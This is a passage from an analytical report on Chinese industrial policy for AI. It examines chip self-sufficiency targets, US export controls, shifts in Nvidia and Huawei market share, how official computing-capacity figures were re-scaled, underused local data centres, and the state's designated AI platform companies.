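All three are well below the roadmap's 49 percent, but the roadmap also started from a much higher number. It put self-sufficiency at 41 percent in 2015, while IC Insights' broader measure, which includes foreign-owned plants, was 10.2 percent in 2010 and still under 16 percent in 2020. The committee may have added up the revenue of designers, factories and packaging companies, which would count the same chip several times. The semiconductor analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey, whom Blaugher and colleagues quote, think instead that the committee overestimated how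 competitive the industry already was. In either case, comparing 16 percent with 49 exaggerates China's shortfall, because the committee was asking for a rise of only eight percentage points in five years.

### What the evaluations found

Boullenois and colleagues chose at least two or three products from each part of an industry and combined trade data, market shares and patents with a survey and interviews. They rated each industry on import dependence, dependence on foreign firms, technology and global competitiveness. They rated information technology "mixed" on all four, but this rating averages strong telecoms equipment with weak chips. China depended entirely on foreign firms for memory chips in 2015, and by 2022 it produced 10 to 15 percent of what it needed. South Korean firms owned about 62 percent of the memory production in China. China's imports of chipmaking machines more than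 tripled between 2015 and 2023.

Blaugher and colleagues checked China's results against the roadmap's targets and judged that it had broadly succeeded in half of the ten industries, but not in chips. They put chip self-sufficiency at 16.6 percent in 2020, close to IC Insights' figure that includes foreign-owned plants, and expected about 30 percent by the end of 2025. In chipmaking equipment, the rate was 16 percent in late 2024, against a 50 percent goal for 2020. They also compare China's 11 percent share of the chip industry's global value added in 2022 with a goal of "over 14 percent" of the world market by 2020. In CSET's translation, however, 14.7 percent is the 2015 starting point and the 2020 goal is 21.3 percent, so China missed the goal by more than their comparison suggests.

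The same researchers found much faster progress in older types of chip, made with processes of 28 nanometres or larger. Cars, appliances and many weapons use them. China-based firms had 33 percent of world capacity for these chips in 2023, up from 19 percent in 2015, and some analysts expect China to be self-sufficient in them by 2030.

*Made in China 2025* (Mischer, 2025), a short commentary from the German think tank MERICS, sorts the plan's ten industries by their market position and their need for foreign technology. It puts advanced information technology in the middle group because China can't make the most advanced chips, but it gives no self-sufficiency rate. Mischer argues that in 2015 the leadership mainly wanted to keep growth from stalling before China became rich, and that self-reliance became the overriding goal only after the United States restricted the Chinese companies Huawei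 and ZTE.

According to all three evaluations, China is behind in advanced chips, which matter most for AI. Their overall grades differ more, partly because Blaugher and colleagues grade against the roadmap's targets, while the other two assess the industries' wider progress.

### Why electric cars did better

The roadmap called for Chinese companies to have 70 percent of the home market for new energy vehicles by 2020 and 80 percent by 2025. Mischer reports that they had 90 percent in the first half of 2024. Boullenois and colleagues count the target as fully achieved. Elsewhere, however, they put the Chinese companies' share of the electric car market at only about 52 percent in 2023, presumably because they use a narrower definition there.

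Greater funding for electric cars does not explain why China did better in them than in chips. State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion by 2024, roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms gained most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established world leader. Like electric cars, chipmaking meets the first two conditions, but it has had strong leaders for decades. Blaugher and colleagues also blame the incumbents' lead and their tight control of specialised intellectual property.

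Electric cars let new companies avoid competing on the combustion engine, where foreign firms had a long head start. Chinese brands did worse in combustion cars, where foreign companies still had around 60 percent of China's market in the first eight months of 2024. China also missed the roadmap's goal for energy-saving vehicles. This comparison within one industry supports the explanation, but not conclusively, because the government also lost interest in combustion engines over the decade.

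Chipmakers have no similar way around lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei with older deep ultraviolet machines. Factories can print finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer more than once, but the extra steps create more chances for error. Blaugher and colleagues doubt that SMIC's process yields enough working chips to meet all of China's demand.

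### What the shortfall meant for AI

Since China had no good substitute, its AI companies relied on chips from the American company Nvidia. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's former share of the Chinese market at about 95 percent. This reliance gave the US government a way to restrict Chinese AI. In 2019 it cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery. In October 2022 it introduced controls covering all of China on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also worked with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to limit their exports of chipmaking equipment.

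President Trump later loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that Chinese companies now also need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow. Chinese policy therefore accounts for part of the drop in Nvidia's sales.

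On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. The rule took effect three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026).

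### Quotas for Chinese chips

Chinese authorities have responded by regulating which chips data centres may use, an example of the shift from subsidies to mandates that DiPippo and colleagues describe. The city of Beijing aims for 100 percent self-sufficiency by 2027, and Shanghai aims for more than 70 percent in AI data centres by the same year, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Local Governments Target 70+% Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency for AI Data Centers* (2025). Gui'an, a development zone in Guizhou province with many data centres, requires about 90 percent in new AI centres. Like the 2015 plan, these quotas leave it unclear whether a Chinese-designed chip made in a foreign factory would count.

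In November 2025, Reuters reported that national officials had gone further by requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* notes that most data centres take at least some state money, so the guidance covers much of the country's computing build-out. But the government did not publish it as a regulation, which makes it easier to relax if Chinese chips prove too weak or too scarce.

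The quotas have drawbacks. Most Chinese AI chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and after technology companies complained, local governments cut the power bills of some large data centres by up to half. DeepSeek reportedly had to delay a new model because of malfunctions with Huawei products that the authorities had encouraged it to use. Boullenois and colleagues found that some companies under pressure to meet chip quotas put Chinese chips in secondary or backup roles and kept foreign ones for critical work, so a data centre could meet its quota and still depend on Nvidia.

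The 15th Five-Year Plan outline calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips. The phrase comes with no percentage target. The local quotas and the guidance on data centres predate the outline, but they suggest what such measures might involve.

### Chinese AI chips in late 2026

Chinese companies now have about half of their home market by number of chips. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for data-centre AI chips in the first half of the year:

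| Supplier | Share of shipments | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | |
| Cambricon | 5% | |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | |
| Hygon | 3% | |

The five Chinese suppliers in the table add up to 47 percent, and IDC tracks six smaller ones. This is consistent with Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, whose title also identifies the main weakness, training leading models. That requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, which is much harder than running a finished model.

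Market share can also rise while supply falls. Nvidia's shipments dropped by 44 percent from a year earlier, which implies a loss of about 530,000 chips. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so its increase made up for at most about half of the loss. Shipment figures also count a weak chip the same as a strong one. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include its advanced B200 and B300 chips. Some analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200, which is a generation older than the B200.

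Other estimates differ widely. The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to around 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's would reach about 50 percent. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has said Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. His claim doesn't match IDC's count for the first half, but the second half may be closer to it. Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) reports that Nvidia's fourth-quarter outlook assumes no data-centre revenue from China.

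Smuggling makes every estimate of China's chip supply less certain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If market surveys miss these chips, China has more computing power and depends more on Nvidia than the official trade suggests.

Chinese chips can now train large models from start to finish. China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to train a model with 285 billion parameters, and the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). Software is improving too. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, so switching to another company's chips normally takes a lot of extra work. FlagOS, a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial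 Intelligence, lets developers run the same model on 35 kinds of chip from 21 manufacturers.

Memory has changed even more since the first evaluations. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had revenue of 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 613 percent from a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). That quarter's revenue was more than twice the value of all the chips Chinese-owned plants in China made in 2020. A worldwide shortage raised memory prices, so output grew less than revenue, but the self-sufficiency rates from the early 2020s are clearly out of date.

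### Whether export controls slowed China or pushed it to self-reliance

Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, said in December 2026 that a shortage of computing power was the biggest limit on developing the company's M4 model, which he gave 50 points out of 100. Blaugher and colleagues judge that controls on chipmaking technology probably delayed China's advanced chip industry further. Tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips and US efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models could widen the gap between the best US and Chinese models through 2027, according to a CNBC report cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

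Huang argues that the controls forced American companies to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Beijing's change of position on the H200 gives his argument some support. Chinese chipmakers had long struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and the controls brought them customers who had few other options. Investors expect this to continue. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported that shares in the Chinese AI chip supply chain rose sharply after the November rule.

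Both views can be right over different periods. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the curbs reduce access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's reasons to develop its own. But the policy predates the controls. China's leaders were funding a domestic chip industry in 2014, and the country was far behind the roadmap in 2020, two years before the nationwide controls began.

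The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. Blocking sales of AI chips to China brings Huawei more customers, but when the United States and its allies block sales of chipmaking machines, Huawei has more trouble making enough chips for those customers. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in mid-2026, so Huawei's sales probably depend more on how many working chips Chinese factories can make without EUV machines than on finding buyers.

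## Computing centres and how local governments respond to targets

The Chinese government also sets targets for the data centres that house AI chips. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power nationwide by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Planners call the AI part "intelligent computing". It runs mostly on graphics processors and similar chips, while most of the rest comes from ordinary servers.

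The target of 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 was modest. China Daily reported when the plan came out that China had 180 EFLOPS in 2022 and 197 by August 2023, about two-thirds of the target. Reaching 300 required growth of about 20 percent a year. CAICT's white paper *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2021) reports that total capacity grew by 55 percent in 2020.

By the end of 2024, the ministry counted 280 EFLOPS of computing power in total and 90 for AI, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Meeting the targets meant adding 20 EFLOPS overall and about 15 for AI within a year.

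| Date | All computing (EFLOPS) | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Numerical precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 180 | | not stated |
| August 2023 | 197 | | not stated |
| End of 2024 | 280 | 90 | not stated |
| June 2025 | | 788 | 16-bit |
| End of 2025 | | 1,590 | not stated |
| September 2026 | | 2,592 | not stated |
| 2030 (target) | | 9,800 | not stated |

### How 90 EFLOPS became 1,590

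In January 2026 a vice minister, Zhang Yunming, put China's intelligent (AI) computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025, China Daily reported. That is almost eighteen times the figure for a year earlier and five times the target for all computing. Most of the increase must come from a change in measurement.

The break came in the first half of 2025. The ministry's figure for June was 788 EFLOPS, and CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) labels the same number "FP16", meaning that it measures calculations with 16-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a chip's rated speed depends on the length used. Nvidia, for example, rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion with 16-bit ones. In the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), an engineer at the chip company Moore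 Threads explains that AI developers used 32 bits at first and later 16, and that going down to 8 doubles efficiency again.

The ministry did not state the numerical precision of its 2024 figure of 90 EFLOPS. IDC and Inspur put China's intelligent computing at 725.3 EFLOPS that year, according to 谷 (2025). That is eight times the ministry's figure, but close to the 788 EFLOPS the ministry gave for June 2025. So the ministry probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit figures in early 2025. The old and new counts may also cover different machines, so precision might not explain the whole gap.

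Dividing the 2025 figure by eight gives about 200 EFLOPS on the old scale, well above the 105 that the target implied. Adding the 190 EFLOPS of other computing from 2024 gives a total of around 390. China therefore almost certainly met the 300 EFLOPS target, and it probably also met the 35 percent target for AI's share. Assuming that other computing grew by about a fifth, as it did in 2024, AI's share would be below 35 percent only if the ratio between the two scales had risen from 8 to about 13 in a year.

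CAICT's 2021 white paper put AI's share of computing capacity at over 40 percent in 2020, so by that method the target for 2025 was lower than the level five years earlier. Someone must have narrowed the definition of intelligent computing before the ministry set the target, and later figures made AI capacity look much larger.

Real growth was still fast. On the newer scale, capacity more than doubled in 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That growth rate implies capacity was about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so it grew by more than 500 EFLOPS in the last quarter of that year. The next three quarters added about 334 each. Builders may have rushed to finish before the five-year plan ended, or the ministry may have started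 counting more sites.

The ministry's new sectoral plan for 2026–2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030 but none for total computing. Meeting the target requires growth of about 44 percent a year from the end of 2025. CCID, another institute under the ministry, forecasts that China will have nearly 10,000 EFLOPS by then. Like the 2023 target, this one is close to the level officials already expect.

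### Why local governments built so much

A national project called Eastern Data, Western Computing encouraged much of the building. The NDRC announced it in 2021 and the government launched it in early 2022. Most of the customers are in the east, but western provinces have cheap electricity, so planners wanted more of the country's data processed there. They chose eight hub regions with ten clusters of data centres. Four of the hubs are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, and the other four are around large cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. According to the Sixth Tone opinion article *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, the NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion).

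Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, did especially well on the official measure. Its computing power passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 level, and the province aims for 190 in 2026, according to China Daily (2026). It invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities in 2025.

But much of the construction took place outside the designated clusters. CAICT cites 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight hubs in early 2025, about 174 of it for AI. The AI portion is almost twice the ministry's national AI figure from a few months earlier, so it must be on the newer scale, which makes it less than a quarter of the national total. The hub figure probably leaves out large parts of the hub regions, because CAICT gives 100 EFLOPS for the city of Shanghai alone in July 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) credits the project with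 China's progress in computing, but the hub count suggests that the project was only one of several causes.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often with little thought to whether the local grid could support them or whether anyone needed them. The 2023 action plan also provided for regular publication of a national index of computing power, which gave provinces a ranking to compete in. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the province came second, with 284 data centres and 88.29 EFLOPS.

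Data centres suit this kind of competition because an official can report a centre's cost and rated capacity on the day it opens. Finding users may take years, and by then the official may have moved to another post.

In a July 2025 Reuters report published by Malay Mail, a project manager at a server company said that investors and local governments expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the centres' computing power, so they tended to build without considering what the market needed. This is one person's view, but it fits the way local governments use public procurement to support favoured industries.

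After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies stockpiled AI chips and many Chinese firms planned to train their own large models. DeepSeek's cheap and freely available models then gave them a reason to stop. Sixth Tone cites a report that only 10 percent of the 144 companies that registered large models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training.

This hit small and remote centres hardest. According to CAICT, training a leading model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more high-end chips, far more than most local centres have. Smaller centres can adapt existing models or run them for users, but chatbots and customer service systems have to respond within about 50 milliseconds. The project manager told Reuters that many western facilities still hadn't met the government's 20-millisecond limit on network delay. CAICT reports that the hubs had basically met this limit, but its claim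 covers links between hubs, and a single centre can still have a slow connection.

### How reliable the figures on idle centres are

Several numbers about China's surplus of data centres circulate in the press, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7,000 licensed computing centres | A CAICT engineer, speaking in June 2025 | Gives no breakdown by size or type |
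| Over 500 new projects between late 2023 and early 2024 | Sixth Tone | Counts announcements, and the article names no source |
| Over 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, against 11 in 2023 | Reuters | A cancelled project leaves no idle building |
| 20 to 30 percent of capacity in use | Four unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters | An estimate with no stated definition of use |

The firmest evidence comes from procurement records, in which Reuters found that state investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investment in 2025 had reached 12.4 billion yuan by July, most of it in the far-western region of Xinjiang. The records show how fast construction accelerated, but not how much of the capacity was used.

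The estimate of 20 to 30 percent is the most quoted and the hardest to interpret, because "use" can mean at least three things: the share of a centre's racks that hold equipment, the share of its computing power that customers have rented, or the share of a chip's rated speed that a job uses. On the last measure, CAICT considers 40 to 50 percent good for a cluster training a model, because chips lose time waiting for data from each other. If the sources meant this measure, 20 to 30 percent would be mediocre but would not mean that the centres were idle. If they meant rented capacity, most of the computing power was not rented.

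Because these measures multiply, a centre that rents out a quarter of its chips, each running at 45 percent of its rated speed, does about 11 percent of the work its official capacity suggests. National totals in EFLOPS add up the rated speeds of installed chips, so they overstate how much computing China gets from them, as such totals do in any country.

In its 2025 report, CAICT acknowledges that utilisation is very uneven and finds that local centres led by state-owned platforms have the most room to improve. It gives no national average but describes some successes. A centre in Ningbo has had more than 80 percent of its capacity in use since January 2023, and one in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, passed 80 percent within three months of adding DeepSeek's models. CAICT was looking for good examples and had already given Lichuan an award, so these figures show only that a small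 local centre can reach high utilisation.

Officials saw the risk of underused computing centres early. The 2023 action plan that set the 300 EFLOPS capacity target also called for closer examination of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use.

### How Beijing responded

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres in early 2025. Reuters reported that the commission tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter said the commission also wanted new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing power and to reach a minimum rate of use, but gave no thresholds. Sixth Tone mentions a separate NDRC goal to have at least 60 percent of the country's data centres online by the end of the year.

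In July 2025, President Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive AI investment by local governments, according to Fortune. The next month, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach. Zhang wanted provinces to choose projects that matched their own resources and industries. Xiong Jijun, a vice minister at MIIT, similarly promised that month to guide local governments on where to put AI computing, Huanqiu reported.

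Planners also want to find users for the centres that already exist. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) is a plan to connect public computing centres so that a customer in one province can use spare chips in another. It called for common standards and national and regional platforms by 2026, and for basic nationwide connection by 2028. Chen Yili, the CAICT engineer who gave the figure of 7,000 centres, described a state-run cloud service that would assign all the work centrally. Customers would state how much computing they needed without having to know which chips would provide it.

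Linking computing centres is difficult in practice. They use chips from Nvidia, Huawei and others, which need different software, and local quotas for Chinese chips add to the variety. Long distances also slow the work, although tests have gone well. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and got more than 95 percent of the performance of a single cluster, according to CAICT. Weak demand may be a bigger problem than the technology. The city of Wuxi has connected 20 centres to a shared platform, but CAICT reports only 17 corporate customers and sales of about 24 million yuan.

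The 15th Five-Year Plan outline continues this approach. Schaefer reads its call for "orderly construction" as an attempt to have the central government again decide where computing centres are built. She thinks US export controls are the main reason, since a country that can't buy enough advanced chips has to get more out of the ones it has. The outline also encourages companies to move to large public cloud services, which use chips more efficiently than scattered private server rooms. Schaefer cites CAICT data showing cloud use of about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States.

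China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the ministry had a nationwide system for monitoring computing power. The ministry's new sectoral plan calls for automated monitoring and better matching of supply and demand to raise utilisation. The plan's 13 main indicators include the 9,800 EFLOPS capacity goal and a limit on how much electricity new data centres may waste, but no utilisation rate. Local officials who compete on measurable results still have a numerical target for capacity and only general instructions about use.

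Energy policy may encourage more building in the west. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026), director of the think tank Carnegie China, finds that the government's June 2026 energy plan treats computing as a new source of demand for solar and wind power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, in a region where the grid often can't absorb all the renewable electricity. A province with surplus solar power now has another reason to build data centres, whether or not AI companies want to use them.

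Local responses vary. Shanghai plans to add AI computing "at a measured pace", Wang (2026) reports in *Shanghai ramps up computing capability to become global computing hub*. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, a smaller city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity and has a 2 billion yuan fund that prioritises power and computing infrastructure. The city had paid out more than half of the fund by June 2026.

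### Whether capacity is still idle in 2026

Demand has risen sharply since the reports of a glut. AI agents, which call on a model many times to complete long tasks, have caused a surge in computing use, according to an IDC and Inspur study in China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). Both organisations have an interest in strong demand, since Inspur sells servers and IDC sells research to the industry. But AI chips are in short supply, so a general surplus of AI computing is unlikely.

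Some places still have trouble filling their centres. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has some of the cheapest electricity in the country and gets more than 86 percent of its data centres' power from green sources. But 郑 and 牟 (2026), writing in a newspaper published by the National Bureau of Statistics, conclude that the city needs further breakthroughs in utilisation and in moving work between regions, though they don't give a utilisation rate.

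Idle chips and a shortage can exist at the same time, because a company training a large model can't replace one big cluster with spare capacity in dozens of small centres. CAICT published evidence of both in 2025. Its *算力经济发展研究报告* described a widening gap between supply and demand in September, and in November it reported uneven use of local centres. By September 2026 China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, according to Xinhua. These are probably busy. The smaller centres from the 2023–2024 boom are more likely to have spare capacity, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

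State-backed centres may also be more useful to large companies than reports of idle buildings suggest. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspent China's four largest technology firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma thinks one possible reason is that Chinese companies rely partly on state-funded data centres.

### Whether computing is a typical case

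Two large studies of Chinese policy documents help show whether local governments usually behave this way. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to record the industries and tools named in each of the about 770,000 industrial policies they counted. To reduce errors, they combined several models' answers to the most important questions, made the models quote the text supporting each answer, and checked that the quotation was in the document. They then linked the policies to data on companies.

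Cities tended to support the industries that higher levels of government had chosen. The tendency was strongest in less developed regions and where city leaders faced stronger competition for promotion. Copying also became more common after 2013, when political control became more centralised. For example, Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 sets an adoption target of 90 percent for 2030, the same as the national figure.

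When cities copied pioneering cities' choice of industries to support, the policy was often ineffective and sometimes harmful. The imitators chose less suitable industries and policy tools. Industrial policies in general brought many new firms into the favoured industries, but their link with productivity was weak and mixed. Fang and colleagues count overcapacity among the drawbacks. Local governments' expansion of computing looks much the same.

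In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) identified 115,679 distinct policies from 2004 to 2020 in a collection of 3.7 million documents and work reports, and traced where each one began and how it spread. Local governments had started 82 percent of the policies in local portfolios. About three-quarters of these spread from place to place without explicit action by the central government.

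After 2013, the share of policies that came from the centre rose by 40 percent, and local governments copied the details of central policies more than twice as often. According to the researchers, much of the shift happened because officials were now promoted for carrying out central policies rather than for inventing their own.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well industrial policies suited the places that adopted them. They checked whether a region already had the right suppliers and whether private companies had wanted to invest in the industry there before the policy. Policies from the centre suited local conditions less well on average, and policies that suited them less well did less to raise output, patents and exports.

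Decentralisation also had a drawback, because officials who competed for the same promotion avoided adopting each other's ideas. These rivals often governed similar places and so had the most to learn from each other. Central orders removed this obstacle. But by the researchers' rough calculation, the loss from badly suited policies was larger than the gain from spreading good ones.

Fang and colleagues found too much imitation, and Luo and colleagues found too little learning between rivals. Both problems can occur together if officials copy the industries the central government favours and ignore useful lessons from competing cities. Computing centres seem to fit this description. After Beijing named computing a priority, places with very different power supplies and customers built similar facilities.

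The two studies' findings may not apply well to computing centres. Their data end in 2020 and 2022, before most of the AI boom, and neither study examines computing centres separately. Luo and colleagues also offer only limited evidence on benefits that cross provincial borders or serve national security. These benefits matter more for computing than for most industries, because a centre in Guizhou can serve a customer in Shanghai and the government wants capacity that foreign export controls can't cut off. Their finding that the losses from centralisation have outweighed the gains may therefore be too pessimistic for computing centres.

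### What duplication costs and what local trials are worth

The direct cost of the idle centres was probably modest for a national programme. If 70 to 80 percent of the 24.7 billion yuan that Reuters counted for 2024 were wasted, the loss would be around 17 to 20 billion yuan, less than Guizhou alone invested in computing the following year. The true figure could be higher, because the procurement records behind Reuters' count may not include spending by private investors and local state companies. Some of the loss fell on local governments already heavily in debt.

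The waste of chips may have mattered more. Export controls had made advanced Nvidia chips hard to buy, and leading AI companies couldn't add the ones in unused local centres to their own clusters.

Some of the unused capacity may be used later. Sixth Tone compares the centres to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid during the dot-com boom. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of those cables went unused for a long time before carrying traffic for Google and Netflix. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. The comparison fits the centres' buildings and power connections better, because they will keep their value for longer than the chips.

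Local trials have also produced useful results. Fang and colleagues found that although cities follow the central government in choosing industries, local governments in richer regions are usually the first to try new policy tools, which other regions and higher levels of government later adopt. In computing, Zhengzhou has reportedly given local technology firms free vouchers for computing time. Shanghai built a platform that sells spare computing capacity from as far away as Xinjiang, and the ministry now wants a similar system for the whole country.

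This makes some of the NDRC's new limits more promising than others. Requiring a project to have a buyer before construction starts would stop many copycat projects but still let a city try something unusual if it can find customers. The ban on local governments taking part in small projects is cruder. It would have prevented many of the failures, but it might also have stopped the centre in Lichuan, which filled most of its capacity within months.

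## How AI companies respond to the plans

Local officials follow national priorities partly because their promotion depends on it. Managers of private AI companies don't rely on the Party for promotion, but they may want public data, state customers, cheap computing or permission to list on a Chinese stock exchange. How closely a company follows a plan seems to depend largely on how much it needs these things. Baidu and iFlytek took on an official role soon after the 2017 AI plan came out, while DeepSeek became famous without such a role and developed closer ties with the state afterwards.

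### The companies that ran national platforms

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek as its first national champions in AI (Meng and Dai, *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI national team*). Each was to build an "open innovation platform", a collection of software, data and tools that smaller companies could use. Baidu's covered autonomous driving, Alibaba's smart cities, Tencent's medical imaging and iFlytek's speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 with a platform for computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision (Zhao 2019, *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*).

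The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019) required the companies running these platforms to be the main source of funding and to commit staff and infrastructure for the long term. The companies had to do research, turn it into products, share data and software, and help small companies and developers. They also had to write annual reports, which the provincial science department checked before they went to the ministry. The ministry could close a platform that harmed society or whose operator stopped doing its job.

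In return, the companies got official endorsement and access to state-controlled sites and data. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists road-testing space for Baidu, city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the judicial system for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. iFlytek worked with Shanghai's courts on a case-handling system, and its software graded spoken exams for high schools in ten provinces. The platform companies could also influence technical standards in their fields, which might be worth more than a grant because later entrants would have to follow those standards.

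Most of the original five are still strong in the fields the ministry gave them. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes iFlytek as the national leader in Chinese speech recognition, SenseTime as one of China's largest vision platforms and Baidu as running some of the country's largest self-driving car trials. But the companies were already leaders when the ministry chose them. DigiChina judged that the platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, since big technology companies in other countries were building similar ones.

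Closeness to the state also exposed companies to foreign trade restrictions. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to iFlytek, SenseTime, Hikvision and several other companies over surveillance in Xinjiang.

The ministry's choices were a poor guide to who would lead in large language models. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu). Only Alibaba ran a national platform. The comparison is partly unfair, because most of the others did not exist in 2019, but it does show the limits of choosing companies by field when the important field may not have a name yet.

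### What government data and money do for AI companies

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether access to government data helps companies. They studied facial recognition companies that worked for Chinese public security agencies, using almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Agencies with many surveillance cameras could give a company much more video for training its software than agencies with few. The researchers compared the software that companies released before and after they won contracts with each type of agency. Both types of contract bring income and official approval, so a difference between their effects is probably due to the data.

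Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. This supports the idea that SenseTime's access to surveillance systems was an advantage. It is much less relevant to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because language models learn mostly from text, and police video adds little to their training.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by the same economists and Wenwei Peng, estimates that government venture capital funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This figure is hard to reconcile with CSET's estimate of at most a few billion dollars a year around 2018, so the economists probably used a much broader definition of an AI company.

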